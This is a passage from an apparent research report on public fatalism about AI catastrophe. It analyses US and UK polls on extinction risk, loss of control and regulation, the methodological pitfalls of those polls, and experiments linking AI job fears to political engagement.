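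Checking whether the groups' names are accurate is harder. The best evidence would be the two probabilities that separate Ruth from Omar, the chance of catastrophe with a serious effort to prevent it and the chance without one. People who score high on inevitability of the harm should, like Ruth, show little or no gap between the two. If the score tracked p(doom) and not the gap, it would be measuring pessimism. Not everybody is comfortable with percentages, so this test would work better in some samples than in others.

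A simpler comparison could use existing questions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions on how far testing an AI system can prevent people from being harmed by it, with answers from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". Someone who believes that no precaution would help should choose a low answer, but someone who merely doubts that the tests are any good may do the same, so the answers should match fatalism only moderately.

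A fatalism scale may also pick up things that resemble fatalism, such as depression. In *Helpful or harmful?*, an analysis of 5,959 American adults, those who agreed with any of three fatalistic statements about cancer had 1.69 to 1.86 times the odds of screening positive for depression. A depressed person may expect nothing to help with anything, and AI items that mostly measure this would be of little use for predicting responses to doom messages. A researcher could give the same people a depression questionnaire and a measure of general trust in government, then check that the AI items still explain something those two do not. It is less clear how fear should relate to fatalism. Keller and colleagues took a correlation of 0.317 between Powe's inventory and fear of breast cancer as a sign that the inventory works. But the two measures share about 10% of their variation, and fatalists who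 have accepted the outcome might well be less afraid than other people.

Research on other AI scales offers a model for some of these checks. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) compared its new scale with emotional attachment to AI, which should be distinct from critical thinking, and with a test for the habit of giving answers that make a good impression. People answering the AI fatalism items might overstate or understate their fatalism, because "we are all doomed" sounds sophisticated in some circles and hysterical in others.

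Repeating the questionnaire after a few weeks would help with the problem that Keeley, Wright and Condit raised. People with a settled belief should answer much the same way both times unless something has happened in between, but people whose fatalistic remarks were a way to relieve stress may not.

The researcher also needs a behavior for the scale to predict, and AI has no yes-or-no behavior comparable to having a mammogram. Writing to a legislator, signing a petition or going to a meeting come closest, but few people do them, whatever they believe. Support for a ban or for regulation is easier to record. But a researcher testing whether fatalism lowers that support cannot also use low support as evidence that the scale measures fatalism, because that would assume the link being tested.

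The most convincing test would be an experiment that gave half the respondents a credible account of how an international agreement could reduce the risk. Their scores on the inevitability of the harm should fall, while their scores on personal powerlessness might hardly change. If every score fell equally, the account had probably only improved people's mood. If none fell, either nobody believed the account or the items do not measure a belief about what can be done.

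## Opinion polls: how many people see AI harm as inevitable

Pollsters rarely use scales like those in cancer research. They ask a large sample single questions and publish the percentages. Since 2023 they have asked Americans many such questions about AI. What a percentage shows about fatalism depends on which belief the question measures.

Some poll questions are about how likely or how worrying a catastrophe is, and the answers measure pessimism rather than fatalism. Pollsters also ask whether people think that nobody can stop the development of AI, or that its effects are beyond control. Agreeing with either statement comes close to fatalism. Other questions are about whether governments and companies are doing enough. A person who answers no may expect them to fail, or may just want them to do more.

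### How likely a catastrophe seems

Politico commissioned a poll within days of the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Of the respondents, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none, and 15% could not answer, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

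Politico added up the top three answers and wrote that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams. The top two add up to only 37%, and many of the people who chose "moderate" presumably think that humanity will probably survive. Even the 17% is open to doubt, because news reports describe that answer differently. Blaze Media writes that these people believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the same poll, writes that they called the risk "almost certain". Some may have meant only that there is almost certainly some risk, which is a much milder view.

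YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and got a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Differences in wording and sample probably explain the gap better than half of the worried people changing their minds in seven months. "Destroy humanity" can mean wrecking civilization without killing everyone, and registered voters are not a cross-section of all adults.

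Only 6% of these voters put AI among their top two issues. Yet 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and that was nearly everyone who thought it likely. Jain's title attributes this to voters not caring. But voters who were resigned to extinction, or who believed it was a century away, would give the same answers. Jain himself argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

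Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans how concerned they were about AI, not how likely they thought harm was. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, questioned from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. People can worry about something without thinking it likely, as parents do about a car hitting their child. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

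Similar majorities predate the September warnings. In May 2023, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. Fewer people were worried when YouGov used the more drastic phrase "end of the human race". In late 2024, 36% of 1,110 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause it, MarketingProfs reports.

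### Whether AI is beyond control

In August 2025 Ipsos polled more than 4,400 adults for Reuters, and 67% believed that AI will have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In the same poll, 71% worried that AI would put vast numbers of people permanently out of work, and 77% worried about political chaos caused by rivals of the United States. The 67% weren't necessarily fatalistic about catastrophe, since the statement didn't mention it and "our" could refer to humanity, to Americans, or to ordinary people who have no say in what companies do. Someone who has just seen a faked video of a politician might well agree with the statement and also think that a treaty could prevent extinction.

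The Yahoo poll of October 2025 included a statement closer to the fear behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Android Central reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would get so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". People can think this likely and still believe it could be prevented. Coxon, who has floated a temporary ban, could call the statement very likely without being a fatalist.

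Other pollsters have asked whether people worry about losing control of AI. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed between 30 July and 4 August 2025 were concerned about "AI dominating humans". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports a CBS News/YouGov poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

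*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. So a third of Americans doubted that today's systems are fully under human direction, about half the share who thought it likely that future systems would escape control.

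In a September 2025 Pew Research Center report, a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, according to MediaWell. They presumably feel that they have too little control, but they may or may not think they could get more. Pew Research Center (2025) calls Americans "generally pessimistic" about AI's effect on creative thinking and relationships. For example, 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to improve that ability.

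### Whether anyone could stop it

The belief that nobody can stop AI is easier to find in interviews than in poll percentages. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026), an Associated Press story on a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, includes interviews with several people. One of them, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up the film "Terminator" and said he had no way of controlling AI himself. He is probably right about that, but he added, "It's going to evolve," which is much closer to fatalism because it is a claim about the technology.

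Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, expects the same thing but minds it less. She said of AI that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own", and that the speed doesn't really bother her. If she means that nobody could stop AI's progress, she is fatalistic about the technology but not pessimistic about its effects.

The poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. It does not show how many people think a government could slow AI development, because someone can call the pace too fast whether or not they believe that.

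Pollsters have also asked what people would like to happen. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Cumhuriyet reports that the statement for a pause described AI as already good enough and cited the need to reduce risks, while the statement against it cited the benefits of more advanced AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a September Quinnipiac poll, about 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. CBS News summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

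People who pick a pause because it would reduce the risk probably don't believe that nothing can be done. They may still be fatalistic about whether a pause will happen. Ruth, who stayed home from the public meeting, could tell a pollster that companies ought to stop and still be sure that they never will.

The share of people who did not choose the pause also doesn't measure fatalism. In the Politico sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not want a pause. Some of them may think a pause is hopeless. Others may think the benefits are worth the risk or that a pause would let China overtake the United States, or they may be undecided.

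### Whether governments and companies will act

Large majorities think the government and AI companies have done too little. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% said the government was doing "too little". In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

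Trust is also low. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. The NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, also found little trust in either party's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who wants more regulation, told the Associated Press that she will think politicians are "all just sitting there" until she sees them do something.

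Her remark could be a complaint or a forecast, and poll results can be just as ambiguous. A voter who says the government is doing too little is describing what it has done so far, which doesn't show whether they think it could do more. To count fatalists, a pollster would need to ask whether the government could control AI if it tried, and whether enough public pressure could make it try. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* shows that voters disagree even about who should try. Of 1,001 registered voters questioned from 12 to 15 December 2025, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% the state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's tables show that a third of respondents to its survey were not sure whether Washington or the states should take the lead, and people who don't know who should act may find it hard to believe that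 anyone will.

| Belief | Poll | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is likely | Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |
| Catastrophe is likely | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% likely | Android Central |
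| Catastrophe is likely | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| Catastrophe is possible | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |
| Effects are beyond control | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, over 4,400 adults | AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% believe it | Futurism |
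| Effects are beyond control | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | "humans won't be able to control it anymore" | 63% likely | Android Central |
| Effects are beyond control | Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | "AI dominating humans" | 69% concerned | Verasight |
| Effects are beyond control | CBS News/YouGov, published 18 September 2026 | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry | CBS News |
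| AI should pause or slow down | Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause or continue development | 48% pause, 31% continue | Blaze Media |
| AI should pause or slow down | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Slowing down AI development | 55% good thing, 13% bad thing | The Straits Times |
| Government or companies do too little | Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% not enough | Quinnipiac University |
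| Government or companies do too little | Annenberg, 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Government regulation of AI | 65% too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government or companies do too little | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry | The Straits Times |

### How wording changes the answers

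A poll that asks about only one statement cannot identify people who agree with almost anything. The survey by Eom and colleagues included two nearly opposite statements, which allows a rough estimate of how many such people there are. Of the respondents, 45.4% agreed that scientific and technological uses of AI will improve ordinary people's lives, and 25.9% disagreed. On the statement that these uses will make life worse, 34.9% agreed and 34.6% disagreed. If everyone had treated the statements as exact opposites, the share agreeing with each would have matched the share disagreeing with the other. Instead, the share agreeing that life will get worse was 9 points higher than the share disagreeing that it will get better, and the share agreeing that life will get better was about 11 points higher than the share disagreeing that it will get worse.

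Part of that gap may come from people who expect AI to improve life in some ways and damage it in others. But if 10 points of the 67% who saw consequences beyond our control came from a habit of agreeing with poll statements, the true figure would be 57%, which is still a majority.

In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both likely, if YouGov put both statements to everyone. Someone could just about hold both views consistently, but many respondents probably took "somewhat likely" to mean only "I can imagine that".

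Eom and colleagues also let respondents answer "neither agree nor disagree", and between 17% and 37% did so on statements about the effects and morality of AI. Without that option, these people would have to pick a side or skip the question, and some of them would be counted in headlines about what most Americans believe.

The answer options can affect a poll's result as much as the question. Verasight offered three levels of concern (somewhat, very and extremely) but only one option for people who were unconcerned, plus one for people unfamiliar with the subject. The 69% it counted as concerned includes the 28% of respondents who were only somewhat concerned. Without them, the figure would be 41%.

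*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave the development of biological or nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question leaves little room for disagreement, because anyone who says no has to rule out a possibility it has just described. The Politico and Yahoo polls also produced figures of 63%, but the three questions measure quite different things.

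Changing the context of a question sometimes makes little difference. In April 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI could end the human race, then repeated the question in a different context. The first poll mentioned a proposed pause in AI development and fears of profound risks before asking the question. The second listed AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, so respondents did not have to assume that AI could end humanity. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned in the second poll. Both polls used the phrase "end of the human race" and the same answer choices, which probably affect responses more than context does.

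YouGov has also asked the question without naming AI, and reports that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the figure doesn't show how many people were concerned about AI.

### Online panels and telephones

Many of these pollsters survey online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. Some members click through without reading. To address this, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, included attention checks, questions that test whether respondents are reading carefully, and weighted respondents by whether they passed.

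Careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs most. Suppose that 2% of careful respondents think catastrophe is certain, and that one respondent in ten picks at random among six answers. Careful respondents would contribute 1.8 percentage points and careless ones about 1.7, so the measured share would be 3.5%, nearly double the true share. If 50% of careful respondents held some other view, the same carelessness would lower its measured share only to about 47%. A small group of strict fatalists would therefore be hard to count in an online panel without attention checks.

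Quinnipiac instead has live interviewers call random telephone numbers. In March they read out four levels of concern about AI without offering "don't know", and only 2% declined to choose one. In the online Politico poll, 15% could not answer the question about the destruction of humanity. Some of the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned" about human survival might have picked "don't know" in an online poll that offered it.

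Recruiting an online panel at random avoids the problem of volunteers but costs more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of this kind, which answered the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The margin of error that pollsters report covers only chance differences between random samples. Fox News warns in its own poll that question wording and order can also influence results.

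### A week of heavy news

Public First polled from 13 to 15 September, five days after Coxon resigned and the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 20 September, and 69% of its respondents had been following reports of AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Someone who has just heard an Anthropic researcher say that AI could kill all humans has an answer ready when a pollster asks about the destruction of humanity, but might have to think about the question a month later.

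The best test of whether the warnings changed opinion is a question that the same pollster asked in the same words before and after them. In September, Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That rise is about as large as the margin of error for a single poll, so it may be chance. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55% in March. That figure had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, without any comparable week of warnings.

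General opinion of AI therefore hardly moved. Fear of extinction may still have risen, because people who already disliked AI over jobs could have started to worry about survival too. The Politico and Quinnipiac questions on survival have no earlier results with the same wording, so they can't show a trend. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, but it asked about a different phrase. The difference between 36% in late 2024 and 73% in September 2026 doesn't show that fear doubled, because the phrase, the survey method and the news all changed between the two polls.

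The AP-NORC poll was published on 8 October, after several more weeks of news, including OpenAI's pause in training its latest models. It too describes opinion during an unusually alarming period.

### How many people see harm as inevitable

An inevitable harm is one that will happen and that nobody can prevent. In 2025, about two-thirds of Americans expected loss of control over AI or some consequence that nobody can manage, but the polls don't show how many of them thought it could not be prevented. Far fewer expected extinction. The 17% who gave the most extreme answer in the Politico poll are probably close to the upper limit of those who see the destruction of humanity as inevitable, because anyone who thinks it inevitable ought to call it almost certain. Some of the 15% who could not answer might also see it as inevitable, but some of the 17% must think that a pause or a treaty would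 change the outcome.

There is much weaker evidence that people think nothing can be done to prevent harm from AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A fatalist might give these answers on principle, or with fraud and job losses in mind, but it is very unlikely that most of the 91% would call guardrails important if they thought guardrails could do nothing.

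In *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs let Americans who called AI unsafe explain why in their own words. The main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. People who complain of too little regulation usually think more of it would help.

Many Americans could still believe that AI will advance whatever anyone does, as Theusch and Opp seem to. People who believe this may also want guardrails and worry about survival, so high support for regulation doesn't rule it out. The polls provide less evidence for or against this form of fatalism than any other. Pollsters could measure it with the draft items on whether the technology is inevitable.

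All of these polls surveyed Americans, whose government has authority over most of the leading AI companies. People elsewhere may feel much more powerless, with good reason, so the American percentages can't be generalized to other countries.

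## Whether fatalism lowers support for AI regulation and political participation

Fatalists may care little for AI regulation if they think rules would achieve nothing. But those who are worried about AI and doubt only that rules will ever be adopted may support regulation more than most people do.

Ruth, who stayed home from the public meeting, puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with or without a serious effort to prevent it, so the risk of catastrophe gives her no reason to want a law. Suppose her sister thinks a treaty would cut the chance from 60% to 10% but is sure that governments will never sign one. The sister has a very strong reason to want the treaty and will tell any pollster so.

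Fatalism should reduce political participation more than it reduces stated support for AI regulation. Telling a pollster that you favor a law takes a few seconds, and people will do it if they think rules are even slightly better than nothing. Someone who believes an AI catastrophe is inevitable might still favor rules because they could reduce fraud or protect jobs. Going to a meeting takes an evening, and most people want some hope that attending will make a difference. A poll that asks only for opinions could therefore miss most of fatalism's effect.

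### What pessimists want from the government

The share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 65% overall, varied widely with the effect they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years:

| Expected effect of AI | Share of adults | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
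| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |

Only about 90 people expected a very positive effect, so the 43% could easily be off by ten points, but the gap between 43% and 83% is still much too wide to be due to chance. The most pessimistic people complain most about missing rules, when they should complain least if pessimism about AI generally led people to give up on rules.

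The figures also limit how many people could be very gloomy fatalists who see no point in regulation. Of those who expected a very negative effect, 17% did not say that the government had done too little. Even if all of them were such fatalists, they would make up less than 4% of American adults. But the other 83% could also include fatalists. Ruth, for example, could say that the government has done too little and mean that it missed its chance years ago. People who expect a very negative effect may also be thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

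### How worry can hide the effect of fatalism

The Annenberg figures compare pessimists with optimists, so they can't show whether fatalists want less regulation than equally worried people who aren't fatalists. Even a poll that measured fatalism could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose that a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI worries them, whether they think anyone can do anything about it, and whether they support regulating it. The results, which are invented, look like this:

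| | Fatalists who support regulation | Others who support regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Worried (600 people) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Not worried (400 people) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 175 of 350 (50%) |
| Everyone | 260 of 350 (74%) | 445 of 650 (68%) |

Overall, 74% of fatalists support regulation, compared with 68% of other people. But among both the worried and the unworried, fatalists' support is ten points lower than other people's. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because worry makes people want regulation and fatalists are more likely to be worried (300 of 350, or 86%) than others are (300 of 650, or 46%). The overall figures mix the effect of fatalism with the much larger effect of worry.

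One way to separate them is to calculate overall support as if both groups contained the same proportion of worried people as the whole sample, 60%. Support among fatalists would then be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%, and among the others 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. The headline "Fatalists want AI regulation more than anyone" would therefore report the poll accurately but mislead readers about how fatalism affects support.

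Adjusting for worry is right only if worry comes before fatalism. If people instead become worried because they have concluded that nobody can stop AI, some of their support for regulation comes from their fatalism, through worry, and a comparison among equally worried people leaves that part out. A single survey can't establish which came first. Fatalists may also differ from other people in age, education and trust in government, which could distort the comparison.

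### Wanting laws from a government one does not trust

Many people in Britain seem to think like Ruth's sister. *What the UK public thinks about AI* presents the UK AI Compass, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults with five focus groups. When asked to choose, 85% said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and almost half had no trust in it at all. So at least 65% of British adults (85 + 80 − 100) both want stronger laws and distrust the government to control the technology.

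This distrust is not quite fatalism. The researchers' interpretation is that people think the government can act but fear that the AI industry has too much influence over it. Someone with that view may still believe that different ministers or an independent regulator would do better. Independent regulators had the highest net favorability of any institution in the survey, at +26. Margaret, a retiree in one focus group, did not think the government could regulate anything on its own, but she wanted it to bring in experts and give them the power to act. Chioma, a policy researcher in another group, said people should demand a government capable of making rules, and that giving up on rules because they had given up on government "would be surrender".

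The question's format may also have raised the 85% figure. It offered two remedies, laws or guidelines, and about 5% of people chose neither. People who think both are useless may have picked laws as the less useless option. It seems unlikely that many did, because 78% also chose the statement that government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, and 44% strongly preferred it.

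### Six groups and their politics

The UK AI Compass also divides the public into six groups, based on patterns in people's answers to questions such as how concerned and how excited they were about AI, whether it was moving too fast, who would benefit, and whether they trusted the government. The idea came from Yale University's *Six Americas* studies of opinion on climate change.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI tools | Other features |
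|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | Two thirds are men; 41% trust the government to control AI |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | 38% trust the government; strongly favor regulation |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | Highest share of professionals; 10% trust the government |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | A quarter can't say whether AI excites or concerns them |
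| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 89% say AI is moving too fast; 3% trust the government |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 67% are 55 or older; almost half are retired |

The Disengaged Traditionalists look most like people who have given up. They are the largest group, and most are concerned about AI, but very few think about it. The researchers expect them to take an interest only when AI changes something in their daily lives. Jeff, a retiree the researchers use as an example of the group, said "I'm glad I'm the age I am now". That may be resignation, but he could also say it because he expects the worst to happen after his death, without having any view on whether others could prevent it.

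Some people in this group seem more dismissive of AI than disengaged from it. When the researchers asked people to explain AI to a friend, 15% of Disengaged Traditionalists described it as something fake, nearly double the national figure. One answered "Fake news and doctored pictures". People who picture AI that way have little reason to fear that it will cause extinction or to feel helpless about that risk.

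Disengaged Traditionalists also responded well to a proposal for rules. Respondents listened to recorded messages and turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment, with 50 as neutral. One message proposed giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government team that tests AI models, legal powers to audit systems and switch off unsafe ones. Disengaged Traditionalists were at 53.5 after 22 seconds, before the message reached its proposal, and finished at 72.1, compared with 72.2 for the whole sample. People who believed that no rule could help would be unlikely to find the message more persuasive as it went on. Some Disengaged Traditionalists may still think that Parliament will never pass the proposal.

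The Alarmed Populists are politically active even though almost none of them trust the government on AI. In the past year, 57% had signed a petition and about a quarter had contacted their MP. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, 53% had signed a petition. By contrast, 45% of the Market Optimists and 53% of the Uncertain Middle did nothing political.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because it compares the share of some groups who signed a petition with the share of another who did nothing. If 57% of Alarmed Populists signed a petition, at most 43% did nothing, which could be only two points below the Market Optimists' 45%. For the Pragmatic Sceptics the maximum is 47%, so in principle they could have been slightly less active than the Market Optimists. The petitions could also have been about any subject, not just AI. The figures do show that people can have no faith in the government's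 handling of AI and still take part in politics in large numbers.

The researchers also report that people who favor stronger regulation are more likely to vote than those who don't. They argue that anxious voters turn to the right-wing Reform UK if they have lost faith in the system and to the Greens if they think it can still correct itself. The evidence for this is mixed. In Scotland, 51% had no trust at all in the government on AI, and Reform's support rose by 21 points. In the East Midlands the share was higher, at 64%, but Reform gained only 11 points. Voting for an anti-establishment party is still political participation, whatever the voter expects it to achieve.

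### Despair in the focus groups

The UK AI Compass comes closest to measuring fatalism in its analysis of the 48 focus-group participants, whom the researchers sorted by what they had said about whether action on AI was still possible. They used the label "Resigned" for those who thought that it was too late or that the industry controlled the system. "Fatalistic" would be a better label, because the category is based on what participants believed and not on any effort they had dropped. The researchers then collected 282 chains tracing how each person moved from a concrete subject, such as ChatGPT, to a feeling and finally to the value at stake.

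The chains more common among fatalists started from AI in general, ChatGPT, or robots performing surgery, moved through machines outrunning people to dread and exhaustion, and ended with the loss of control over one's own life. The chains of people who still saw a point in action started from the rich and powerful, or from AI companies' use of British books and music, and ended with sovereignty and visible action by institutions. The researchers conclude that speakers can turn despair into a demand by naming a culprit and a remedy, but deepen it when they talk about AI as a force of its own. They also cite Bauhr and Grimes's analysis of more than 70 countries, which found that exposing problems without offering a remedy led to resignation and lower political engagement.

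The causation could easily run the other way. A person who has already given up has no reason to work out who is responsible, and so will talk vaguely about machines. The researchers recorded conversations but didn't check whether the despairing participants were less likely to sign petitions, vote or march afterwards.

### Fear for jobs and withdrawal from politics

Stronger evidence that a gloomy view of AI reduces engagement comes from research on employment. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analyzed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who saw AI as replacing labor, rather than creating work, were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. The associations held after controls for attitudes to technology, political views and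 social background. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, lists discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy as examples of engagement.

According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, these data date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale. On average, then, Europeans at the time leaned only slightly toward the view that AI destroys jobs.

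The correlation could have several causes, including a general dissatisfaction that extends to both AI and democracy. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain. Some were shown a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and the others were shown the opposite. Those shown the future with job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the development of AI. A second experiment, with 1,200 Americans, had the same result. Both samples were nationally representative, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. An earlier preprint of the paper relied on a single experiment with 400 Americans.

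Participants were randomly assigned to scenarios, so the difference in their answers must come from what they read, but it is less clear which scenario caused it. The experiments compared bad news with good news, so reading about job losses may have reduced interest in politics, or reading about new jobs may have increased it. The experiments also measured only people's stated willingness to engage, not whether they did.

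The researchers also did not examine why the scenarios had this effect, according to the press release. Fatalism is one possible explanation, since people who imagine AI destroying jobs may conclude that it will do so whatever they say. But they may also be angry with politicians for letting it happen, or have decided to spend their energy on finding a safer job. Granulo suggests telling people that the course of AI is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. This should work well if fatalism causes the effect, but it may do little if anger does.

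Most importantly, the experiments concern jobs, not extinction. A worker who fears for her job can retrain, move to another trade or hope for unemployment benefits, so she still has other ways to protect herself if she withdraws from politics. People can't protect themselves individually from extinction, which could make political action seem more necessary than it does with jobs, or could make the whole subject seem too big for politics. The experiments can't show which of these effects would occur.

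People who withdraw from politics may still want AI regulated. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of its respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills and to have a range of other bad economic effects. People who expected AI to replace workers favored taxing and regulating it. Together with Granulo's experiments, this suggests that the same belief can raise support for regulation and lower people's willingness to act for it. However, the two results come from different samples, so confirming this would require measuring both in the same people.

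### Signing a petition and meaning to sign one

One experiment did measure both. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. A quarter to a third read nothing about AI beforehand. The others read a statement by a fictional politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about what AI and automation would do to the economy. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table gives the change each statement caused, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

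| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement about AI and jobs increased demand for action and left willingness to sign about the same. If the bad news had made people feel helpless, that willingness should have fallen. Instead, the reassuring and even-handed statements lowered it.

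This is hard to reconcile with the result of Granulo and colleagues, whose gloomy scenario made people less willing to engage than a cheerful one did. The difference may be that Battiston's pessimistic politician also promised policies to protect workers, and this combination of threat and remedy should favor danger control in Witte's model. It may also matter that clicking on a petition is a smaller commitment than engaging with the politics of AI. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that alarm about AI makes people passive. The effects on opinion also faded. When Battiston's team questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted from politicians.

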